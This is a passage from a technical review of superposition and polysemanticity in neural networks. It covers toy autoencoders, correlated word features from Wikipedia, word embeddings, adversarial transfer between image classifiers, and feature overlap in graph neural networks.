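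A similar threshold appears in the theory of sparse autoencoders. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, with at least n² neurons, each of n features very probably has a neuron focused on it alone before training begins. The proof does not rule out that fewer neurons would be enough.

Because incidental sharing depends on the path of training, there may be remedies that take less compute. Lecomte's group suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps. They hope each copy will end up with one of the features. If the noise decided the outcome for each feature independently, both features would end up on the same copy half the time, so the procedure might need repeating.

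Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a related form of splitting in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained eight neurons to recognize when at least one of eight groups of four inputs was fully on, and the network reached 78.7% accuracy. They then divided each neuron's input connections between two new neurons, pruned the network to keep the number of nonzero weights constant, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept each group of inputs together, and to 88.7% when the split was random. Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer features sharing the same neurons. Eight neurons could in principle detect eight groups, one each, so poor allocation during training may have contributed to the original errors. The experiment did not separate the effect of poor allocation from that of having too few neurons, and the gains shrank as the initial network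 got wider.

### A control without input structure

Because of incidental polysemanticity, shared neurons in a wide layer are not enough to show that input structure causes overlap. Suppose a researcher trains a layer of 1,000 neurons on 100 correlated features and finds three neurons with two meanings each. The layer has more than enough neurons for the features, so a shortage does not explain the sharing. But chance alone would produce two or three shared neurons under the toy model's conditions, so the result is not evidence that the correlations caused the overlap.

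The researcher needs to train a control network with the same width, penalties and distribution of starting weights on data without the pattern. Shuffling each feature's values separately across the inputs would remove the associations between features while preserving how often each one is on. It would also change how often features appear together, which affects how much sharing a neuron hurts performance, so the comparison has to account for that rate. The effect of the pattern is then the difference in overlap between the two sets of runs. The same comparison helps in studying other side effects of training, such as low-rank solutions in graph networks.

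Repeated runs provide a second way to check whether features share a neuron by chance or because of the data. In the toy model with 1,000 neurons, a given pair of features shares a neuron in about one run in 2,000. Across all 4,950 pairs, the expected number that share a neuron in both of two independent runs is about 0.001. If the same two features did share a neuron in both runs, the data would be a more likely explanation than chance. Retrained copies of InceptionV1 allow a similar comparison in a real image classifier.

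Varying the width also helps, but only over a wide range. Incidental sharing is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width m only halves it. In a study that went no further than doubling, this slow decline could easily look like the plateau that the strong form of the claim predicts.

Researchers cannot directly shuffle the features in trained language models, so they need other baselines. One is a network with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) shows that this baseline matters because interpretable latents alone are not evidence of what training or the data contributed. Researchers can also vary one property of the text at a time. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses a two-by-two design to separate neuron overlap due to shared word forms from overlap due to compression.

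## Features that occur together

The simplest structure to add to such a control is co-occurrence. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, each word is evidence for the other, so a readout of "Christmas" that picks up some "December" may be more accurate. Overlap can therefore help in a way it could not when features were independent. The strong form of the claim depends on whether overlap remains useful when every feature could have its own direction.

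### Correlated features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues added correlations to their toy autoencoder in two ways. In a correlated set, a single random draw turned all the features on or off together, while their values stayed independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be on at a time. Most of the models had two hidden dimensions, so the researchers could plot the feature directions.

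*Toy Models of Superposition* describes an "order of preferences" in how a model arranges features. When the model had room, it gave correlated features orthogonal directions. With less room it placed them side by side, and with less still it merged them, representing only their combination (a + b)/√2 and losing the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tended to point in opposite directions.

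Interference explains this order. Opposed directions work only for features that rarely appear together, because the two cancel when both are on. Features that lie side by side raise each other's readings. This is roughly right when both are on, but less accurate than orthogonal directions.

One experiment used six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were rare, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the two directions in each pair merged into one. This solution matched that of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In a larger model with two correlated sets of features, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the model as a whole had more features than dimensions.

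In these models, features overlapped because there were too few dimensions, and co-occurrence influenced which features overlapped. Co-occurrence even reduced overlap among the features in a co-occurring set when there was room to separate them. All of these layers were bottlenecks, so these results do not test the strong form of the claim.

### Ten thousand words of Wikipedia

Features in real text correlate in much richer ways than in pairs. To study these correlations with known features, Prieto and colleagues built a data set from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. A sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears in them and 0 otherwise. They then trained the toy autoencoder, with hidden layers much narrower than 10,000, on about 1.6 million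 such samples.

The output for feature i again combines signal and interference:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum over the other features j is the interference. If the features are independent, the interference carries no information about xᵢ, so the signal has to do all the work and |wᵢ|² should be close to 1. If they are correlated, the interference can supply part of the answer.

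Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together, and the layer has one dimension in which both words have a weight of 0.71. When both are present, each word's output is 1, with 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from the other word's. When both are absent, each output is 0. The reconstruction is perfect even though the two directions are identical. It would fail only if one word appeared without the other, in which case the model would output 0.5 for both.

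Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and derive a general version for an autoencoder without a ReLU. At the best weights, the interference on feature i equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ minus the reconstruction error. The covariance of the features records how strongly each pair varies together, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If this rank is at most m, the width of the hidden layer, the error is zero and the interference adds exactly the part of xᵢ missing from the feature's own signal, |wᵢ|²xᵢ. The covariance of "Hong" and "Kong", for example, has rank 1.

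Real text is less regular, but a fairly small number of directions captures most of its variation, so the remaining error can be small. Some of that error consists of false positives, which occur when the words that usually accompany a given word appear without it. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these, so the same model can use helpful interference and filter out the harmful kind.

Weight decay favours such solutions because their weights are smaller. If each of n features has a direction of about length 1, the squared weights add up to about n. The best solution without a ReLU projects the data onto m dimensions, and its squared weights add up to m. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the sum is 800 instead of about 10,000. The projection may reconstruct the data less accurately, but its total loss is still lower if the penalty on the weights is strong enough.

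Stated this way, the reduction in squared weights shrinks as the layer widens and disappears when m equals n. But a projection's total squared weight depends on how many directions it keeps, and data of rank r need only r directions, however wide the layer is. With two dimensions available, "Hong" and "Kong" could have orthogonal directions, with squared weights that sum to 2, or share one direction, with squared weights that sum to 1. Both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, and weight decay selects the shared direction. The features then overlap even though the layer is wide enough to separate them, but this depends on a correlation that real pairs of words rarely reach.

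### Months, the Beatles and Roman numerals

Month words in Wikipedia are correlated cyclically, so January appears more often with February and December than with August. PCA on the data places the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the directions learned by an autoencoder with a ReLU and 1,000 hidden dimensions. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Seasonal words lay near the months they appear with, so "December" added to the output for "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled, so a passage that listed every month did not produce a false "Christmas".

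The model reconstructs some words largely from the words that appear with them. The researchers measured this by comparing the model's output for a word in real passages with its output when that word was the only one present. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero alone. Context improved the word's reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", 81% of those containing "Christmas", and all of those containing "mbar", a unit of air pressure.

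Here, the overlapping features represent related words. A direction that responds to both "Beatles" and "Lennon" is less puzzling than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and it is doubtful that such a direction should count as polysemantic. Constructive interference is good evidence that co-occurrence can cause features to overlap, but weaker evidence that co-occurrence causes individual neurons to respond to unrelated things.

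Most recoverable words also did not depend on a linear arrangement. In a model with 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover 522 words, the most frequent ones, despite their overlap. Another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

When the researchers plotted the directions of the 4,000 most frequent words, a model with 200 dimensions showed distinct clusters of verbs, names, sports terms and so on. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back, as the argument about weight norms predicts. The plots show which words are neighbours but not how large the cosines are. Clusters also appeared among words that the model reconstructed poorly (R² below 0.3), so a sensible position in the plot does not mean that the model represents a word well.

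The researchers also varied the input's structure by changing how much text each sample covered. Longer samples had variation concentrated in fewer directions, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the autoencoder's output, as expected. However, longer samples also contain more active features, so the comparison changes two things at once.

Prieto and colleagues measured the total overlap within two groups of words, the months and the first ten Roman numerals, as they widened the hidden layer. Both groups began in an ordered arrangement, but the months became orthogonal to one another at a width where the numerals were still ordered. The researchers attribute the difference partly to frequency, because errors on common words add more to the loss, so those words receive more of the available space.

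### The overlap disappears at full width

The months are a problem for the strong form of the claim. They stopped overlapping in a wider layer, even though their cyclic correlations had not changed and the layer was still narrower than the vocabulary.

The autoencoders with 12 features are a cleaner test because some were wide enough to represent every feature separately. Prieto and colleagues generated each sample by picking a point on a circle, blurring it slightly, and switching each of 12 artificial months on or off at random, with higher probabilities for months near the point. Neighbouring months were therefore on together more often than distant ones. As described earlier, the ReLU models had lost the circular arrangement by width six and all overlap by width 12, where WᵀW approached the identity.

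This is because co-occurrence in these data is only a tendency, and any combination of months can occur, including January and August without the months between. In a narrow layer, overlap improves reconstruction of typical samples by filling in months that usually occur together, but it introduces errors in unusual samples. Once an autoencoder can implement the identity, it can reconstruct both kinds of sample without error, so if it is trained only to reconstruct its input, it gains nothing from overlap. This holds for any pattern of correlations that leaves the covariance at full rank. In further experiments with figure-of-eight and spherical patterns, Prieto and colleagues again found that ReLU models followed the pattern of the data in two or three dimensions and departed from it in wider layers.

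This result is consistent with the text experiments, because the text models always had far fewer dimensions than words. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has one for every ten words. The group also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far in a text, but its residual stream had only 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of 16,000. In the experiments that varied width up to the number of features, features overlapped because there were too few dimensions, and co-occurrence explained how the overlapping features were arranged.

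### Weight decay with room to spare

That conclusion may depend on the loss. The identity is the best solution for reconstruction alone, but most large networks train with weight decay. The case of "Hong" and "Kong" suggests that weight decay can keep features overlapping in a wide layer, and the following original example shows that it can do so even when the features are imperfectly correlated.

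In a simple example, a tied autoencoder without a ReLU or biases, x′ = WᵀWx, reconstructs two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average squared error plus λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Both parts of the loss depend on W only through G = WᵀW, a 2 × 2 matrix with the squared lengths of the two features' directions on its diagonal and their inner product off it.

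The calculation is easier in terms of the features' sum and difference, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. If the autoencoder scales a component with variance s by a factor g, that component contributes

s(1 − g)² + λg

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = 1 − λ/(2s), as long as λ is below 2s. The penalty thus shrinks the component with less variance more. Correlated features differ little, so their difference is the component that shrinks most, and this draws the two directions together.

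Half the gap between the two factors is the off-diagonal entry of G:

w₁·w₂ = λρ / (2(1 − ρ²)), for λ below 2(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, the factors are 0.94 for the sum and 0.50 for the difference. The inner product is 0.22 and each direction has a squared length of 0.72, so the cosine is 0.31, an angle of about 72 degrees. The total loss is 0.344, compared with 0.38 for the best orthogonal pair.

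The table gives the cosine for other values. The cosine is the same whether the layer has 2, 20 or 2,000 dimensions, because the loss depends only on the table G, and two directions can form any permitted G in two or more dimensions.

| Correlation ρ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

The first column has no penalty and corresponds to the result with 12 features, where correlation alone leaves no overlap. The first row has no correlation and corresponds to the control from the previous section, where the penalty shortens the directions but leaves them orthogonal. Overlap therefore requires both correlation and a penalty. In the bottom right cell, λ exceeds 2(1 − ρ), so the difference component vanishes and the two features merge. Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs also merged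 in two dimensions, but here the features merge however many dimensions are free.

This overlap also produces shared neurons. If two directions have a nonzero inner product, at least one neuron has a nonzero entry in both, so it responds to both features.

The result is a special case of a theorem in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019), which covers autoencoders that learn the encoder and decoder separately, with a penalty of λ on the squared weights of each. The best solution scales each principal direction by 1 − λ/σ², where σ² measures how much the data vary along it, and drops the directions for which σ² is below λ. (A single penalty on a tied matrix, as in the example, halves the effect.) The paper also proves that the trained encoder and decoder are transposes of each other, so each feature's readout has the same direction as the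 feature. At least in linear networks, weight decay on both layers therefore stops separately learned readouts from correcting for overlap.

The size of this effect depends on the penalty relative to the variance of the features. With λ = 0.001 and a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 produces a cosine of only 0.001. But a feature that is 1 in 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.01. Dividing λ by that variance makes the penalty about a hundred times as strong, and the cosine rises to 0.13. Rare features that nearly always appear together are therefore the most likely to overlap in a wide layer.

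The example supports the strong form of the claim within narrow limits. It meets all three earlier conditions, since the network is wide enough, the width varies, and the correlation varies at fixed width. But it is a calculation about the minimum of a linear model's loss, and the model's only task is reconstruction. Repeating the sweep with 12 features under weight decay, at widths of 12, 24 and 48, would directly test the same prediction in a ReLU model.

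### Word vectors that store co-occurrence

Overlap can also survive at full width without weight decay if the training objective rewards it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from counts of which words appear near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their frequencies and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which they appear together. The model learns to approximate a table with the entries

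Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

An entry in the co-occurrence table is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, the inner product of two word vectors equals their entry in the table (assuming the table has no negative eigenvalues, which the researchers treat as an approximation). The vectors of words that co-occur more than chance predicts therefore overlap even at this width, and adding more dimensions does not change the overlap.

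The autoencoder and the embedding model are trained on data with similar statistics but produce opposite results at full width because they have different targets. An autoencoder has to reproduce the words, and overlap adds errors, whereas an embedding model has to reproduce the co-occurrences, which it stores as overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of correlation depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective.

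The circle of months follows from the co-occurrence table. If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the one before, and its principal components are sine and cosine waves around the year. The pair of waves with one cycle a year usually has the largest amplitude, and plotting the months along that pair gives a circle. Waves with more cycles add ripples in further dimensions. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from regular spacing to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory, from the co-occurrence of chords.

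Two words' vectors can overlap even if the words don't appear together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings), and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the original entries. The information came from seasonal words, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

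Shared companions produce this indirect overlap only under compression, when there are fewer dimensions than words. At full width, the inner products would match the edited table, including the deleted entries, and the circle would disappear. Direct co-occurrence produces overlap at any width in these models.

It is less clear which case applies to language models. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circles and curves in the internal activations of large language models as well as in word embeddings. A language model learns to predict the next word, which depends on co-occurrence but differs from fitting the table of counts. Its residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has words. The results show that co-occurrence shapes how directions are arranged in large models, but not what would remain of that arrangement in a model wide enough for every feature.

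### The same geometry in run after run

If the data determine which features overlap, separate training runs should produce the same overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a small classifier. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to pick the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a bottleneck, such as two dimensions for seven classes.

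The researchers trained networks of the same width on three kinds of input. In the first, all the evidence was independent. In the second, classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together. In the third, the classes had a cyclic order, and neighbours tended to appear together. For each kind of input, the researchers compared the table of cosines between class directions across 45 pairs of training runs.

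With independent inputs, the arrangements varied widely between runs. With paired inputs, the two members of each pair ended up orthogonal, but the rest of the arrangement could vary. Cyclic correlations produced nearly the same arrangement every time. The group also constructed adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it, and tried each attack on a network from another run. The attacks exploit the overlaps, so they work on another network only if its overlaps are similar. The attacks succeeded 5% of the time for independent inputs, 33% for paired inputs and 98% for cyclic ones.

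This is strong evidence that co-occurrence affects which directions overlap, because the researchers varied the structure of the input while keeping the width fixed. It also distinguishes this overlap from incidental overlap, which should differ from run to run. The orthogonal pairs fit the order that Elhage and colleagues found. A classifier that compares the evidence for two classes cannot treat evidence for one as evidence for the other, so constructive interference is less useful there than in an autoencoder.

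But Stevinson and colleagues found that the class directions became orthogonal when the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at that width. The autoencoder with 12 features also showed no overlap at full width.

The result was less clear-cut for image classifiers, where class directions still overlapped somewhat when there was a dimension for every class. The group trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs and inserted a bottleneck before the final layer. On CIFAR-10 (ten classes), the mean absolute cosine between class directions fell from 0.61 with a two-dimensional bottleneck to 0.12 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), it fell from 0.16 with 20 dimensions to 0.06 with a hundred.

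For ten classes, the remaining overlap can be explained without the data. A classifier only compares scores, so it can spread its class directions evenly around zero without losing accuracy, which gives every pair a cosine of −0.11. For a hundred classes the same arrangement gives −0.01, so most of the 0.06 must have another source. The cosines correlated at 0.92 across runs even at that width, which suggests that they come from the images rather than from chance. The researchers also report that classes with similar appearance, such as cats and dogs, tend to lie closer together. These results give some support to the idea that features overlap even when the layer is wide enough to separate them, but the experiment stopped at one dimension per class, and the layer may represent more features than the class labels.

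In another experiment in the same paper, Stevinson and colleagues removed the bottleneck, giving the classifier 384 dimensions for ten classes, and varied the weight decay. As they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 2, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6. The attacks also followed the pattern of overlap between class directions more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can thus make a wide layer behave like a narrow one, as in the worked example. But the images were the same throughout, so this experiment isolates the effect of the penalty, not that of co-occurrence.

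### Circles and maps without co-occurrence

Some orderly arrangements of directions are not caused by features appearing together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two numbers co-occurred more than any others. The vectors the network learned for the numbers still formed circles.

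The circles arise because the network gives each number an angle and represents the angle's cosine and sine, from which later layers can work out the angle of the sum. The group calls these value-coding features, because the amount of activation along a direction represents a quantity. A presence-coding feature, such as "this passage contains the word December", only indicates whether something is there.

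A second network learned the relative positions of the 1,000 largest cities in the United States, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair again appeared once. Linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, so the network had in effect learned a map.

To check that the networks used these values, the researchers removed parts of the learned vectors. When they kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the rest (over 90% of the dimensions) with averages, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on addition and from 98% to 93% on the cities. When they removed only the value-coding directions, accuracy fell to 3% on addition and 22% on the cities.

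Whether such a circle contains overlap depends on what counts as a feature. The computation uses two features, the cosine and the sine, which can lie along two orthogonal directions. Neighbouring numbers have similar values of both, so on a circle with 113 evenly spaced points their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If "the number is 5" and "the number is 6" are instead counted as separate features, nearly all of the 113 directions overlap, and an observer might conclude that the layer has far too few dimensions. The vectors for 5 and 6 also cannot interfere with each other, because each input slot holds only one number at a time.

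These cases should therefore not count as evidence that input structure causes overlap. Including them would bias a test of width in particular. If the task requires the angles of points on a circle, there is no reason to expect a wider layer to separate those points. The cosines between number vectors could then stay high at any width and look like the plateau that the strong form predicts.

The distinction is harder to draw in trained language models. Researchers have found maps of cities and timelines of events in them, and these look like value-coding features. Karkada and colleagues showed that co-occurrence can also produce such arrangements. Nearby places appear together more often in text, and linear probes recover coordinates even from simple word embeddings, which perform no geographical task. Finding a map with a probe therefore does not show whether it comes from co-occurrence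 or from a computation that needs coordinates. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the arrangement matches the co-occurrences in the data. This works in their small models but is not decisive when nearby cities also appear together in the data. Removing the map's directions, as they did in the small network, would at least show whether the model uses the coordinates.

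## Message passing on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. A graph neural network keeps a vector for every node, and each layer adds neighbouring nodes' vectors together with the same weights. This can put two features on the same direction whatever the loss rewards. Co-occurrence, by contrast, affects overlap through the loss, because training settles on whatever arrangement of features lowers the error. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) found that overlap stayed large in one task although each node's vector had four times as many channels (coordinates) as there were named features. This appears to support the strong form of the claim, so it matters how they measured overlap and what else could have produced it.

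### Layers, neighbours and pooling

In a message-passing layer, each node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them with its own and transforms the result. Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis (2023), in *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, give the update rules of the common variants. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the new vector of node v is

hᵥ′ = ReLU( Σᵤ W hᵤ / √((1 + dᵥ)(1 + dᵤ)) ),

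where u runs over v itself and its neighbours, dᵥ is the degree of v (its number of neighbours), and W is a learned matrix that all nodes share. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the vectors without dividing and passes the sum through a small network of its own. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each neighbour gets, much as attention heads do in a transformer.

Mixing node vectors can destroy information at any network width. In a graph of two connected nodes, a GCN layer computes the same vector, ReLU(W(h₁ + h₂)/2), for both nodes, no matter how many rows W has.

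A node needs at least k layers to receive anything from a node k steps away, as *Position* (2026) states in a discussion of long-range problems in graph networks. To classify a whole graph, the network then pools the node vectors into one, channel by channel. If a channel has the values 3, 1, 0 and 0 at four nodes, mean pooling gives 1 and max pooling gives 3.

### Features per axis and the Welch bound

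To estimate feature directions for whole graphs, Pertl and colleagues used centroids, each the average pooled vector of all held-out graphs that belong to one class only. For properties of nodes, and some properties of graphs, they trained linear probes and used each probe's weight vector as the direction. They kept only features that the network had learned to some degree. A centroid counted as active if the network recognized at least half of the graphs in its class and confused fewer than half with any other class. A probe counted as active if its AUC was at least 0.60. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

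The first measure, the superposition index (SI), is the number of features per effective axis. Stack the k active directions as rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which record how far the set extends along each of its principal axes. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ,

EffRank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) and SI = k / EffRank.

An SI of 1 means that k features use k axes equally. The second measure compares the mean squared cosine between directions, c, with two reference values. Let r be the effective rank, rounded up. Random directions in r dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 1/r. The lowest possible value is the Welch bound, μ = (k − r)/(r(k − 1)), or zero if r is at least k. It is the earlier lower limit on total squared overlap, averaged over pairs. The Welch-normalized overlap is

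WNO = (c − μ) / (1/r − μ),

so 0 is ideal packing, 1 is random, and anything above 1 is worse than random.

An original example with four features shows how the two measures behave.

| Arrangement of four directions | SI | WNO |
|---|---|---|
| All orthogonal | 1 | 0 |
| Two orthogonal pairs, cosine 0.95 within each pair | 1.34 | about 0.9 |
| Two orthogonal pairs, identical within each pair | 2 | 0 |
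| Spread through a plane at 45-degree steps | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, two features share one direction and two share another, yet the four count as ideally packed because the WNO measures packing only within the two dimensions they occupy. The four directions form a tight frame, and as Shi and colleagues note, the individual cosines in such a frame need not be equal. A low WNO therefore means little without a low SI. The second row shows that the SI can be modest even when two pairs of features are nearly indistinguishable.

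Pertl and colleagues also prepared the data differently at the two levels. Before computing the WNO, they removed the largest shared direction from the graph-level features but not from the node-level probes. They reasoned that pooled vectors have a common offset that would otherwise dominate, and that node probes need not have one. This choice can change the WNO greatly. For example, 16 directions with a cosine of 0.25 between every pair have a WNO of 1, the same as random directions, but removing their common direction lowers it to 0.

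### Sixteen types along a chain

The graphs in the width experiment were simple chains. Each node either had one of 16 types or was blank, and the network had to report every type that appeared on two adjacent nodes. All the chains had the same shape, so differences in graph structure could not affect the result. The first layer had 16 channels, and Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the second. They trained these networks without weight decay, so it cannot explain any remaining overlap.

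In all three architectures, overlap fell as the second layer widened, rose near 16 channels, then fell again. The paper attributes the rise to two competing effects of extra width, which makes it easier both to form new features and to spread out existing ones. On this account, the network uses the added width near 16 channels to form features, and resumes spreading them out once it has formed them all. The number of active features did level off at about the width where overlap peaked, which fits this explanation. Because that number changed with width, the measures compare different sets of features at different widths.

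Past the bump, the graph-level centroids approached an SI of 1 and a WNO of 0, as the shortage-of-width explanation predicts. But the node-level features (probes for "this node is type t" and "this node is next to type t") often settled at a WNO of about 1 or higher. With 16 features in 16 effective dimensions, a WNO of 1 corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.25.

The node-level result resembles the plateau that the strong form predicts, but it could have other causes. A shared direction among the probes would be enough to produce it, as in the example of 16 equal cosines. Sixteen channels also may not have been ample at node level, since the two families of probes together make 32 features. Finally, the loss does not directly constrain the node features, because it depends only on the pooled vector, from which a linear readout can separate the classes.

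Message passing does force one kind of overlap in this task. In another original example, a long chain has one node of type t, every other node is blank, and a GCN has no bias terms. Away from the ends of the chain, the GCN sums the vectors of each node and its two neighbours, giving each a weight of one third. After one layer, the typed node and both of its neighbours have the same vector, ReLU(wₜ)/3, where wₜ is the column of W for type t. The features "is type t" and "is next to type t" therefore have a cosine of 1 at any width.

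A second layer separates them only by length. If the typed node has the vector s, its neighbours have ⅔s, and the nodes two steps away have ⅓s. The network thus encodes distance from the typed node as length along a single direction, much like the value-coding features of the previous section. The shared matrix W causes this overlap, so a layer with a separate matrix for each node's own vector could avoid it without extra channels. The published curves for "is type t" do not show this overlap between the two families, because they compare the 16 types with one another.

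### Four cycles in sixteen channels

Pertl and colleagues then removed the node types, so that only the graph's structure carried information. Each graph contained some mixture of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. These cycles shared no nodes, and randomly placed edges, or bridges, connected them. The network had to output two labels: whether the graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it contained both a square and a pentagon. The only input at each node was its degree.

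The group trained three-layer networks with 16 channels per layer, using 250 random starts for each architecture. They probed the last layer before pooling for four node-level features, such as "this node is inside a triangle", and the pooled vector for four graph-level features, such as "this graph has a triangle". The table gives the share of runs in which at least one pair of directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9, and the share in which every pair did.

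| Network | Pooling | One node-level pair | All node-level pairs | One graph-level pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | about 1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |

Several of these percentages do not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 250, so the group probably excluded some runs, perhaps those with inactive probes.

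If the directions were random in 16 dimensions, fewer than one run in 100,000 would contain such a pair. The pairs that aligned most often were triangle with square and pentagon with hexagon. Many of the networks with overlapping node-level features still classified every test graph correctly, so their pooled vectors carried the information needed for the task.

The particular pairs that overlapped count against co-occurrence as the explanation. The labels make triangles occur with hexagons, and squares with pentagons, so co-occurrence should have made those pairs overlap instead. It may have done so at graph level, since in GINs with mean pooling the triangle direction aligned with the hexagon direction after pooling. But the probes could also produce this pattern, because if two motifs tend to appear in the same graphs, a probe for one can succeed partly by detecting the other. The graph-level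 cosines alone therefore do not show how the network stores the motifs. Node-level probes avoid this problem because no node belongs to two cycles.

### Closed walks and the view from one node

Pertl and colleagues attribute the node-level alignment to closed walks, routes along edges that return to their starting node. If A is the matrix recording which nodes are connected, the diagonal entries of Aᵏ count the closed walks of length k. A few message-passing layers act as a low-degree polynomial in a normalized version of A. Detectors for different cycles must then reuse the same few powers, so detectors for cycles of similar length would resemble each other. For instance, every node on an isolated square, pentagon or hexagon has two closed walks of length 2 and none of length 3. The square first differs at length 4, with eight closed walks per node instead of six.

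However, these networks have no direct access to closed walks, because they apply the powers of A to a list of node inputs, which sums over all the walks that leave a node, whether or not they return. Nikolentzos and colleagues proved corresponding bounds for GCNs and, ignoring biases, GINs. When all the inputs point in the same direction, as they do when each is a single positive number such as the node's degree, the difference between two nodes' vectors after k layers is limited by the difference between their sums over walks of length k, with each walk weighted by the input at its last node.

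On an isolated cycle of any size, every node has degree 2 and 2ᵏ walks of length k. A message-passing network whose nodes have no identifiers therefore cannot distinguish two triangles from one hexagon, a standard example given in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019). In the cycle experiment, the bridges supply the missing information, because a node with a bridge has a higher degree than the rest of its cycle.

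An example constructed for this report shows how much three layers can compute from this. Suppose one bridge connects a cycle of n nodes to the rest of the graph, so that exactly one node in the cycle, the marked node, has degree 3. Suppose also that everything beyond the bridge is the same for every n. A node next to the marked node can reach it in one step, or in n − 1 steps by going the other way around the cycle.

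| Cycle | Steps to the marked node | Within reach of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 and 2 | both |
| Square | 1 and 3 | both |
| Pentagon | 1 and 4 | only the short way |
| Hexagon | 1 and 5 | only the short way |

After three layers, this node's vector can differ between a square and a pentagon, because the long way around reaches the marked node within three steps only in the square. The vector is the same for a pentagon and a hexagon, whether it has 16 channels or 16,000, because walks of up to three steps from the node pass through the same sequences of degrees in both. A fourth layer would distinguish the pentagon from the hexagon.

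A pentagon node two steps from the marked node can also reach it in three steps the other way, and no hexagon node has the same view. Three of the pentagon's five nodes have exactly the same view as some node in the hexagon. One of the square's four nodes matches a node in the pentagon in this way, and none of the triangle's nodes matches one in the square.

This limited view explains the alignment of pentagons with hexagons well. It does not explain the alignment of triangles with squares, which was among the most frequent even though three layers can separate the two shapes at every node. Something else must cause that alignment, whether the smoothing effect of the layers or the way training uses them. The actual graphs in the experiment could also have several bridges per cycle, which would give some nodes more information. Repeating the experiment with four layers would test the explanation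 directly. If the limited view is the cause, alignment between pentagons and hexagons should fall noticeably more than alignment between triangles and squares.

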